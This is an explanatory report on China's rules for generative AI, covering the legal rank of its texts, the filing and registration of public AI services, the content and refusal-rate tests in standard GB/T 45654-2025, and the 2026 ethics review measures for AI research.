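# China's rules on generative AI: children's use, job displacement and control over development

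## China's AI rules and their legal force

China was among the first countries to write binding rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, and it did so without a general AI law. Since 2022, ministries, standards bodies and courts have each written their own texts, which differ widely in legal force.

China's rules on generative AI differ in legal force and in whom they bind, so three common claims about them are each partly true: that China bars children from AI, that it forbids employers to replace workers with AI, and that the state decides what may be built. A binding ministry rule keeps everyone under 18 from using simulated partners or relatives, but not chatbots in general. Courts have ruled against employers who dismissed a worker because software took over the job, but they applied ordinary labour law, and the government's own plan on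 AI and jobs mostly encourages action rather than requiring it. Companies must satisfy the regulator before they open certain AI services to the public, but those rules largely do not cover models that never leave the laboratory.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

The National People's Congress (NPC) is the national legislature. It passes statutes, most of them through its smaller Standing Committee. The State Council, under the premier, is the central government and issues regulations for the whole country. Most of the work on AI happens one level further down:

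- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and public AI services. It doubles as an office of the Communist Party.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after the telecoms, software and electronics industries.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning commission, which steers investment and economic policy.
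- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, including those who deal with network security.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation handles consumer protection and competition, and oversees national standards.
- The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security is responsible for employment and labour relations.

The courts, with the Supreme People's Court at their head, decide disputes and guide one another through published opinions and cases.

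### The texts in order of date

Most of the dates below come from Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The last two entries come from the court's own announcement, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), and a news site's reprint of the government document, 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026).

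- 1 March 2022: the rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- 10 January 2023: the rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media such as deepfakes, take effect.
- 15 August 2023: the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Measures) take effect.
- 1 September 2025: the rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect.
- 20 March 2026: several regulators issue measures on the ethical review of AI work.
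- 15 July 2026: the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services (the Companion Measures) take effect, three months after their publication on 10 April.
- 7 September 2026: the Supreme People's Court publishes an opinion on AI disputes, much of it about liability.
- 23 October 2026: the State Council's General Office publishes its opinion on AI and jobs (the Employment Opinion).

Half of the items on the list date from 2026. In *China's new AI rules*, Sarah Zhao, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, describes that year's new texts on ethics, human-like AI and AI agents as a move from broad principles to detailed, operational rules. The list includes no statute. China still had no national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the business outlet Caixin (财新网); the day before, an NDRC official had promised faster work on a comprehensive one.

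### What each kind of text can do

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a statute about how to make law, sets the order of rank. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the legislature's work, says the law has "semi-constitutional status". The constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes, State Council regulations and ministry rules. Policy opinions, technical standards and published cases are not part of this ranking, although in practice companies pay close attention to all three.

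A statute binds everyone in the country, including ministries and courts. The Standing Committee normally debates a bill at three meetings before it votes, and the president signs the result. No statute deals with AI alone, but several apply to it. Since 1 January 2026 the amended Cybersecurity Law has had an article on AI, which commits the state to support research and to strengthen ethical norms and safety supervision, but places few obligations on companies. The older, general statutes impose more. The Civil Code applies when a chatbot defames someone, the Personal Information Protection Law when a developer trains a model on people's data, and the Labour Contract Law when an employer dismisses staff. Depending on the statute, a breach can lead to a fine, a damages claim or a prosecution.

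The premier signs **State Council regulations**, which either implement a statute or cover matters within the State Council's own powers. None is devoted to AI. The closest is the regulation on network data security, in force since 1 January 2025, which requires providers of generative AI to manage the security of their training data. Companies must obey it as they would a statute, and penalties can be heavy. Under the Civil Code, a contract that violates a mandatory provision of a statute or State Council regulation is generally void, but violating a ministry's rule does not by itself void a contract.

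Departmental rules make up most of China's binding AI law, including the 2023 Measures and the Companion Measures. The State Council's *法规规章备案审查条例* (2024), a regulation on the review of lower-ranking texts, defines a departmental rule as one that a ministry or similar central body makes within its own remit, on the basis of statutes and the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. When a subject falls within the remits of several bodies, the Legislation Law requires either a State Council regulation or a joint rule. Five bodies therefore signed the Companion Measures: the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator.

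A departmental rule binds the companies and people it covers. However, Article 91 of the Legislation Law forbids a ministry to add to anyone's duties or cut their rights without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. The State Council's order on rule-making, 国务院 (2017), repeats the ban almost word for word. This is why the 2023 Measures begin by naming the statutes they are based on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

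The low rank also explains why the fines are so small. Where no higher-ranking legislation sets a penalty, a ministry may create one, but the State Council caps the fine at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if the breach affects life and health and causes harm. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. These caps match the maximum fines that Latham & Watkins report for the Companion Measures (about US$15,000 and US$30,000). The regulator's stronger sanction is an order to stop the service. Where a breach of the rule also breaches a statute, the statute's penalties apply.

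A provider that believes a ministry has exceeded its powers cannot ask a court to annul the ministry's rule, but it can sue over a decision the regulator made under that rule. In such cases, judges decide on the basis of statutes and regulations and only "refer to" (参照) ministry rules. *论规章* (刘, 1991), written soon after that phrase entered the law on suits against the government, records that lawyers argued about it from the start. On the usual reading, a court applies the rule if it is consistent with higher law and may otherwise disregard it in the case at hand.

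The other check is within the government. Ministries and local authorities must file their texts for review, and the Justice Ministry looks for conflicts with higher law. Between January and mid-September 2026, it reviewed 1,463 regulations and rules and took action on 74, about 5%, according to *扎实推进全面依法治国和司法行政事业高质量发展*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (齐, 2026). Some of the 74 had created business licences without the power to do so, and others had softened penalties set by higher law. The report mentions no AI rules among them.

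Departmental rules all have equal rank, so a new one does not replace earlier ones. An AI companion app must comply with the Companion Measures as well as the 2022 algorithm rules, the deep synthesis rules and the 2023 Measures.

**Policy opinions.** An opinion (意见) issued by the State Council's General Office is an instruction within the government. The Employment Opinion is addressed to provincial governments and the State Council's ministries and agencies, not to companies. Employers are only "encouraged" (鼓励) to give affected staff early warning, and a firm does not break the law by ignoring this. Officials, however, answer to their superiors for carrying the document out. Human resources and planning departments at every level have to coordinate the work, according to Xinhua's summary, *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (新华网, 2026).

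An opinion can still affect a company indirectly if an authority that must approve a project takes the opinion into account. To turn the encouragement into a duty, a ministry would need to issue a departmental rule, and that rule would need a legal basis. Under Article 91, a decision or order of the State Council can serve as that basis. The General Office issued the Employment Opinion with the State Council's consent, and the Opinion puts no direct duty on employers. A rule based on it alone would therefore have a weak legal basis.

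Technical standards set out how to do something, such as mark a synthetic image or test a model's answers. Their legal force varies. A mandatory national standard binds much as a rule does, and one accompanies the 2025 labelling rules. Companies may choose whether to follow a recommended standard, and guiding technical documents carry even less force. In May 2026 the standards authorities approved eight of these documents at once, the first on how AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) connect with one another. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new texts, includes them alongside a guideline on AI ethics from the national cybersecurity standards committee.

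Departing from a voluntary standard is not an offence in itself, but a regulator may use the standard to judge a company's safety assessment, and a company that wants to launch will then follow it. A draft standard for grading the security risks of AI applications appeared in July 2026. It binds nobody until the authorities adopt it, though China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) treats it as something for companies to prepare for.

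A **typical case** (典型案例) is a decision that a court or arbitration body publishes as guidance. It settles the dispute between the parties but does not bind other courts. The well-known rulings on workers who lost their jobs to AI are typical cases, so headlines saying that China has "banned" AI layoffs overstate their effect. Individual rulings can also differ in outcome. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the courts' own newspaper, 人民法院报, mentions two rulings on AI "hallucination", in which a model presents falsehoods as fact. The provider won the first such case in the country but lost another in which the model had invented criminal charges.

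The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 carries more weight than any typical case. Its 24 articles guide courts at all levels in applying existing statutes, but they give regulators no new powers. A member of the court's judicial committee called the opinion a "normative document" (规范性文件), which has less legal force than a judicial interpretation, the form the court uses for rules that judges may cite as law. The drafters could not reach a consensus on some points, such as copyright in AI output and fair use of training data, and left them open. For now, the court intends to guide judges on those points with reference cases.

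### Why "interim measures" are fully binding

The 2023 Measures and the Companion Measures both have "interim" (暂行) in their titles, but companies cannot treat them as trial rules and wait for a later law before complying.

A departmental rule gets its force from the way a ministry makes it. Under the Legislation Law, a meeting of the ministry's leadership decides on the text, the head of the department signs an order, and the ministry publishes it. None of these provisions gives a rule less force because of its title or makes an interim rule lapse after a set period. The legislature did set a time limit for local governments that act on an urgent matter before a local regulation exists. If they want to keep their measures beyond two years, they must ask the local legislature to enact them.

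"Measures" (办法) is no sign of weakness either. Ministries may not call their rules *tiaoli* (条例), the usual title of a State Council regulation, as 国务院's *行政法规制定程序条例* (2001) provided in its 2017 version. The same article reserved "interim" for State Council regulations made on a special mandate from the legislature, so at that level the word marked the source of the power and had nothing to do with doubtful force. (The State Council has since revised this procedure, with effect from 1 July 2026, as Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports.)

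Chinese rules do not normally apply to conduct that took place before they came into effect. From 15 July 2026, the Companion Measures prohibited companion apps from offering a virtual girlfriend to a 16-year-old. An app that did so in June 2026 did not breach the Measures, though it may well have breached older rules.

"Interim" means only that the drafters expect to revise the text, which can take a long time. In 1998 the State Council issued interim regulations on the registration of public institutions such as schools and hospitals. These lasted 28 years, until their replacement took effect on 1 December 2026, according to 新华网's *中央编办、司法部负责人就《事业单位登记管理条例》答记者问* (2026), an interview with the officials in charge.

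## What a service must do before it opens to the public

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), or the 2023 Measures, apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that doesn't offer one has no duties under them. A company that does has duties about content, data and users, and its model usually has to pass review by two levels of officials before launch.

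### What "the public" means

Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide the mainland public with a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and cultural bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. Soon after the text came out, the law firm Han Kun (2023) read this as excluding research and internal applications. The exemption does not depend on a model's size or ability, so the Measures do not apply to even the country's most capable model until the mainland public can use it, though rules on ethics review can apply earlier.

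The text never defines "public", and some companies have wrongly assumed that a product has not launched if they call it a beta. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a guide to the filing procedure by a team of Beijing lawyers and researchers (崔, 范, 魏 and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the common mistakes. The team interprets the rules as covering any test phase open to unspecified members of the public. On that reading, a trial with fifty named employees is internal use, but a test that anyone can sign up for is a launch.

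Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", another phrase that the Measures leave undefined. In practice it reaches well beyond social networks and news apps, and 崔 and colleagues warn that any service that gives the public information or interacts with them may qualify. The first products of foreign companies to complete a filing were a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant, a Volvo assistant and a Tesla customer-service bot.

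### Where the line falls

A bank that builds an assistant to draft memos for its staff is exempt and does not have to file anything. If it puts the same assistant into its customer app, it is serving the public and the exemption no longer applies, even though every user has an account with the bank. The exemption lifts only the duties in the Measures, so the Personal Information Protection Law covers staff and customer data in both cases.

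Many developers sell access to a model through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers, and it is harder to tell whether the rules cover them. Article 22 counts companies that work through "programmable interfaces" as providers, so a developer can't avoid the rules just because users reach its model through another company's app. But Article 2 still requires a service to the public. An API that any developer can sign up for most likely meets that test. A model that a supplier installs for one hospital, for the doctors' use only, has a good claim to the exemption. The text gives no clear answer for a lot of ordinary business software that falls between these two cases. Whether or not it is exempt, a supplier may have to file its algorithm separately. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by lawyers at Han Kun, points out that the deep synthesis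 rules place that duty on technical suppliers as well as service providers.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. The Measures do not mention this practice. They define the technology (models) separately from the service (using models to generate content for the public), and weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. The better reading is therefore that publishing weights alone is not a service. Anyone who runs the weights behind a public app is certainly a provider, and so is a developer that also runs a chat website, as most do.

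If a French start-up opens a chatbot website to the whole world, never advertises in China, and acquires some users in Chengdu, it is arguable whether it provides a service to the mainland public. Article 20 makes that question less important. If a service provided from abroad does not meet Chinese requirements, the CAC can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it, which means blocking it. Latham & Watkins treat the 2023 Measures, unlike the Companion Measures, as expressly covering foreign providers, and the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) gives ChatGPT as an example of the services they regulate.

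### From the first phone call to the public list

The Measures contain almost nothing about procedure. The steps appear in local guides, such as Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and the details differ by province. A company with its own model takes the following steps in order.

1. The company contacts the CAC's office in its province and asks for the filing form. In Beijing it first returns a questionnaire by email and then brings the model in for a test on the spot, and the office hands out the form only after a pass. Guangdong holds a similar trial run.
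2. It assembles the file: the form, a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the rules its data annotators follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the model itself, writes up the results in the safety assessment report and opens test accounts for the officials.
4. The provincial office reads the documents and runs its own tests. If the model fails, the company revises the papers or the model and submits again.
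5. The provincial office forwards a successful file to the national CAC, which calls in experts, consults other authorities including the industry ministry and the police, and tests the model once more. A company that fails at this stage has to start a new filing.
6. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list.

崔 and colleagues report that Guangdong asks for twenty test accounts, ten with the company's safety filters switched on and ten with them off. Officials can therefore see what the model produces without filters and how much the filters catch.

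The same guide allows one month for preparing data, two for training and two for adjustments before the company submits anything. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a company that sells help with filings, the authorities do not guarantee a processing time, and a full filing can take several months. Once the service is running, it must display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product page.

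The algorithm filing is older and simpler than the model filing. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a provider enters its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a public description in an online system within ten working days of starting the service. This is the only filing that Article 17 mentions. The model filing, with its two rounds of official tests, grew out of the regulator's practice under that article. Many companies have to complete both, which the industry calls "double filing" (双备案).

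### Filing a model and registering an app

Most companies that offer AI features send their users' questions to someone else's model and display the answers. If a filing for that model is already complete, the app needs only a registration (登记).

| | Filing (备案) | Registration (登记) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Companies that offer their own model, a fine-tuned model or open weights they run themselves | Companies whose app calls a filed model without changing it |
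| Safety assessment report | Required | Not required |
| Who handles it | Provincial office, then the national CAC | Local CAC office |
| What the company receives | Filing number | Launch number |
| New in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total by 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

A company that fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on its own examples, needs a full filing instead of registration. A tutoring company can register if it only sends pupils' questions to a filed model along with a page of instructions. If it trains the model on its own archive of corrected homework, it has changed the weights and needs a full filing. According to Sabio, letting the model look things up in the company's documents often stays within registration, though the local office makes the final decision. Registration is less demanding than a full filing, but the company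 must still hand over blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts, and the provincial office still tests the app.

A company cannot register a Chinese app built on an unfiled foreign model. 崔 and colleagues list services based on unfiled foreign open-source models among the typical failures and advise companies to choose a filed base model. The national standard on safety tests does not require a filed base model.

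The totals in the table come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. The new filings in those two months included three services that run on phones and one human-like interaction service. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The first ten months of 2026 added 497 filings, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. Registrations are growing faster than filings. Local offices completed 224 in September and October. They had completed 133 in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

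These numbers cover only successful filings. The CAC's notice doesn't give the number of refusals or of companies that gave up, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from it. A fine-tuned version of someone else's model needs its own filing, so the total of 1,245 is not a count of independently developed Chinese models.

Local governments pay companies to file. Guangzhou's Huangpu district offers up to one million yuan (about US$150,000) for a first filing if the company also puts the model to exemplary use. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to five million yuan per company for filings and registrations combined. These districts see a filing number as a sign of a serious AI company, and they compete to have more filings.

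### What a model may not produce, and what may go into it

Article 4 lists the forbidden content, and it binds users as well as providers. A service must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of civic ideals. It may not produce content that incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Article 4 also bans fake and harmful information. Most of these rules already applied to the Chinese internet, and a phrase like "harming the nation's image" can be interpreted as broadly here as it was there.

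The rest of the article would look familiar to a European or American lawyer. Providers must work to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation or health, starting with their choice of training data. They must respect intellectual property, trade secrets, privacy and reputation. They must also take effective steps to make answers more accurate, though the Measures don't require them to guarantee accuracy, which no provider could do.

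Article 9 strengthens the content rules by making the provider responsible as the producer of what the model generates, so a chatbot company cannot claim that it merely hosts other people's words. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop and remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. It must also label synthetic images and video.

On training data, Article 7 requires:

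- data and base models from lawful sources;
- respect for other people's intellectual property;
- consent for the use of personal information, or another ground that the law recognises;
- effective measures to improve the quality, truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data.

Article 8 also requires providers to give clear rules and training to the people who label data by hand, and to spot-check their work. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its data came from and how it labelled them. The Measures contain no figures, so companies turn to the technical standard to find out how much unlawful material is allowed.

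### The tests in GB/T 45654-2025

The current standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, but its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports, and 崔 and colleagues tell applicants to base the safety assessment on it.

The national standard builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The earlier document had a clause on assessing the supply chain of a model's hardware and software. The national standard leaves this out and instead calls for regular security audits of frameworks and code. Several companies whose services are assessed against the standard helped to draft it, including Baidu,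 Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The standard sorts what can go wrong into 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of the core socialist values (8 risks, closely following the prohibitions in Article 4);
- discrimination (9);
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets (5);
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health (7);
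- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information, counselling and finance (2).

Before collecting any data, the company tests a random sample from each source, which may be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not use the source at all. After collection it samples the data again and applies the same limit. In a sample of 500 forum posts, for example, up to 25 may contain such information. If 26 do, the company may not use the forum, even if it could have filtered those posts out.

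All the data then go through filters, and the assessment covers what is left. For each type of data (text, images, audio, video), reviewers check at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be clean. Software also scans at least a tenth of the whole volume, of which 98% must be clean. The standard does not explain why the second figure is higher, but perhaps its drafters expected people to notice things that keyword searches miss.

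A company also may not collect web pages whose owners have barred automated collection. It needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information, and it must let users switch off training on their own input, for example through a setting within four clicks of the main screen. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced, given the intense competition in the industry.

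To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can largely choose which risks the remaining 870 cover. From this bank it draws at least 1,000 questions for human reviewers and at least 1,000 for automated checking. In both rounds, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

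The 90 per cent threshold lets one test answer in ten break the content rules, but the test uses the model's raw output, before any filtering, and questions designed to probe for these risks. Ordinary questions, such as those about train times, lead to bad answers far less often. The finished service also has filters, including a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries that the company updates every week.

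Two more tests deal with refusals. One uses questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The other uses questions that it must not refuse, about China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and revolutionary martyrs, and about gender, age, occupation and health. Each question bank holds at least 500 questions, and each test draws at least 300 of them. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Because of the second test, a provider cannot simply train its chatbot to change the subject whenever China comes up, and must train it to give acceptable answers.

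The document's main text sets the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate as requirements. The sample sizes, the refusal rates and the 96% and 98% figures appear only in an appendix marked "for reference".

### A worked example

A company tests a new general-purpose chatbot, using the smallest samples that the appendix allows.

| Test | Sample | Finding | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
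| Answers, human review | 1,000 | 83 contain a risk | 91.7% clean | at least 90% | Pass |
| Answers, automated check | 1,000 | 64 contain a risk | 93.6% clean | at least 90% | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | 288 refused | 96% refused | at least 95% | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 | 18 refused | 6% refused | at most 5% | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it wrongly refuses 18 of 300 questions, three more than the limit. The appendix treats the model's output as compliant only if it meets every expected result, so good scores elsewhere do not make up for the extra refusals. The company retrains the model to refuse less often. In the next round it wrongly refuses only 12 questions, or 4%, but it also answers 16 that it should have refused. This lowers its refusal rate on the first set to 94.7%, and it fails again, this time for refusing too few. Developers everywhere face this trade-off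 between refusing too much and too little, and the standard leaves them little room.

The standard also allows no margin for sampling error. A model that wrongly refuses exactly 5% of all such questions would still fail a 300-question test by chance roughly four times in ten. A careful company therefore aims to do much better than the thresholds require or tests with larger samples.

### Identity checks, app stores and foreign services

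A listed service still cannot allow anonymous use. The 2023 Measures require providers to have an agreement with every registered user, and Latham & Watkins note that the duty to verify real identities comes from the deep synthesis rules. Under those rules, providers can verify users by mobile number, identity card number or the state's online identity service, and must not let unverified users publish content. Logging in by text message is usually enough, because Chinese phone numbers are registered to a real name. Under GB/T 45654-2025, providers should also monitor what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal material.

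App stores also screen AI services, and did so before the Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. It told the developers that they lacked the required licence and referred them to the deep synthesis rules, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). Since July 2026 the Companion Measures have also required stores to verify the safety assessment and filing of companion apps, which need an extra assessment.

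The standard also covers models that run on the phone itself, without sending questions to a server. They need a built-in module that screens output against a keyword list, keeps safety logs and fetches updates whenever the phone is online. On 15 July 2026 the CAC published a list of seven such services, including Apple Intelligence, according to 网易数码, *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026). Apple will reportedly work with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba to offer it, according to Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026).

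The best-known American chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have no official service in mainland China. Both the companies and the Chinese state restrict access. The companies leave the mainland off the list of places they serve. OpenAI did so when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months before the Measures took effect, and in July 2024 it began to block Chinese traffic to its API. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they are based. The Chinese state filters ChatGPT and Google's services at the network level, a practice much older than Article 20. Someone in Shanghai who wants to use ChatGPT therefore has to get around both the Chinese filter and OpenAI's location check. If either side lifted its restrictions, the other's would remain, and OpenAI would still need a filing.

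### Is filing a licence by another name?

Formally, the filing is not a licence. The Chinese word for it, *bei'an* (备案), means putting something on record, whereas a licence or permit is *xuke* (许可). The 2023 Measures treat the two separately. Article 23 requires providers to obtain an administrative permit where a statute or State Council regulation calls for one, which would be odd if the filing in Article 17 were already a permit. The algorithm filing in Article 17 is due *after* launch, as one would expect of a notification. The Administrative Licensing Law also bars ministries from creating licences by departmental rules such as the Measures, so the filing would be unlawful if it were a licence.

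Enforcement has at times seemed aimed more at getting unregistered services to file than at closing them. In 2025, officials in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without a filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to file.

In practice, though, the model filing has nearly all the features of a licence. It comes before launch, and officials examine its substance, test the product twice and can reject it. The Guangzhou guide uses the word for examination and approval (审批) to describe the provincial stage. After officials made three Shanghai websites take down their AI functions, the sites restored them without an assessment, and the city's CAC office opened its first penalty cases under the Measures. The US and Chinese press also describe the process as approval, with Engadget writing of "regulatory approval" for Apple and the state newspaper China Daily running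 the headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

The second view is stronger for anyone planning a product, because a company that needs official approval before it opens is applying for permission, whatever the form is called. The label still matters, mostly to the company's disadvantage. Applicants for a true licence have a statutory deadline for the decision and a right to written reasons for a refusal, but the Measures give neither to companies that file.

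## Controls on research and model development, in China and the West

A Chinese laboratory that offers nothing to the public doesn't have to make a filing, and no AI rule bans it from building a particular kind of model. It also doesn't need a licence to start a training run of any size. But some projects need approval from an ethics committee, usually the laboratory's own, and for a few sensitive kinds of project, a panel of outside experts must check the committee's work.

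A government can control AI development by banning the development of systems with certain capabilities, reviewing the plan for each project, or imposing duties only when developers release a system. China's filing system takes the third approach. Project review is newer in China and less well known, and bans on capabilities hardly exist in China or the West.

### What nobody may build

The closest China comes to banning any kind of AI research is in the Science and Technology Progress Law, revised in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The law prohibits research and development that endangers national security, harms the public interest or people's health, or violates research ethics. It covers both private and public laboratories but names no technology, so a researcher could not tell from it whether she may train a model to find flaws in software. Officials have a lot of room to interpret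 terms like "public interest", so the lack of a specific ban gives laboratories only limited assurance that their work is legal.

Ordinary law also applies to work that is never released. This includes the Personal Information Protection Law and the Criminal Law, which punishes anyone who supplies programs made for breaking into computer systems, whether a person or a model wrote them. A national standard also covers the security of data for training and fine-tuning. China finalised it in April 2025, according to CSET (2025), the Georgetown University centre that translates Chinese technology policy, though CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it wrote.

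The Companion Measures prohibit certain design goals, such as making users emotionally dependent, but they too apply only to services for the public in mainland China.

### The 2026 ethics measures

The rules on project review come from the trial Measures for the Ethical Review and Services of AI Science and Technology (the ethics measures), which ten bodies led by MIIT signed. The measures took effect on 20 March, the day the ministries issued them, because their last article puts them into force on the day of issue. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), a machine translation of the official notice, has 20 March under the signatures and gives 2 April as the day of publication. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a note by lawyers at Han Kun, say instead that the measures both came out and took effect on 2 April.

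Their legal rank is lower than the name suggests. The ministries circulated them under a joint notice with a document number, without the signed order that a departmental rule needs, so they appear to be a normative document. Such a document ranks one step below the 2023 Measures and cannot create penalties of its own. Article 32 therefore leaves punishment to existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law.

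The ethics measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They do not exempt work that stays in-house, so a project can fall outside the 2023 Measures and still need an ethics review.

#### Who needs a committee

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own projects. The text refers to the general ethics review measures of 2023 for who must have a committee. Article 4 of those measures requires an institution that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set one up if its research touches an ethically sensitive field. Other institutions may set one up if they see a need. The article does not define "sensitive". A company that designs software to comfort lonely people probably needs a committee, but a start-up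 that trains a model to read invoices can reasonably do without one.

The committee must include people with backgrounds in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a full meeting. Small firms that cannot staff a committee may use a "service centre" set up with the backing of local or central authorities, and researchers without an employer must use one. A centre may not do both the original review and the later expert check of the same project.

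#### How a review works

The project leader submits a research plan, an assessment of the ethical risks with an emergency plan, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan has to explain how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who is likely to use the product. The committee normally has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it.

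The committee looks at six things: human welfare, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. Under controllability, members check whether the system copes with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can steer it and intervene, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies. These are sensible questions to ask the developer of an autonomous agent, but the text sets no tests or pass marks for them, so much depends on how well the committee understands the technology.

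If the risk is no greater than in everyday life, two committee members can decide under a simplified procedure. If they reach a negative finding, have doubts about the content or disagree with each other, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours.

#### Which projects go to outside experts

MIIT and the science ministry keep a list of activities that need a second look. Duan and colleagues and Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, describe what is on it:

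- human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

Duan and colleagues think that companion robots could come under the first heading, mass-market virtual presenters under the second, and some industrial robots under the third. None of the three headings involves computing power.

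The second heading is the hardest to apply to a laboratory. Its wording comes from Article 17 of the 2023 Measures, where it describes a service with an audience, and a model without users cannot mobilise anyone. But the list covers development, so the drafters evidently meant to include some systems that do not yet have users. A laboratory building a general-purpose chatbot would be wise to assume that it needs the outside check.

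A model that helps to design toxins plainly poses a risk to life and health, so the laboratory's own committee has to review it. But it does not merge with a human being or shape opinion, and if it only answers questions, it does not take decisions by itself. As the list is worded, such a model could well escape outside review, even though Western legislators worry most about models of this sort.

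The laboratory's committee first reviews any project on the list. Central state-owned companies, and universities and institutes that belong to central bodies, then apply to the responsible ministry for the expert check, while everyone else applies to the provincial authority. The expert panel examines whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and makes sense, and replies within 30 days. The committee makes the final decision in light of that reply. After approval, it must review listed projects again at least every six months and other projects at least every twelve.

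Article 26 waives the expert check for activities that already require filing, registration or approval by law, if officials consider ethics as part of that process. Duan and colleagues give the example of a companion product whose safety assessment and filing already cover ethics. Oddly, a laboratory that keeps a system to itself must undergo the expert check because it has no filing to rely on, while a company that markets a similar system may be able to skip the check.

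#### What a refusal means

A refusal stops the project at that institution. The committee has to give reasons or suggest changes, and the project leader has three working days to appeal. If the appeal has good grounds, a new decision follows within seven working days. The team can also redesign the project and apply again. The ethics measures don't turn a refusal into a general ban, so another laboratory's committee could approve a similar project. Committees can also suspend or end work they approved earlier if the risks have changed.

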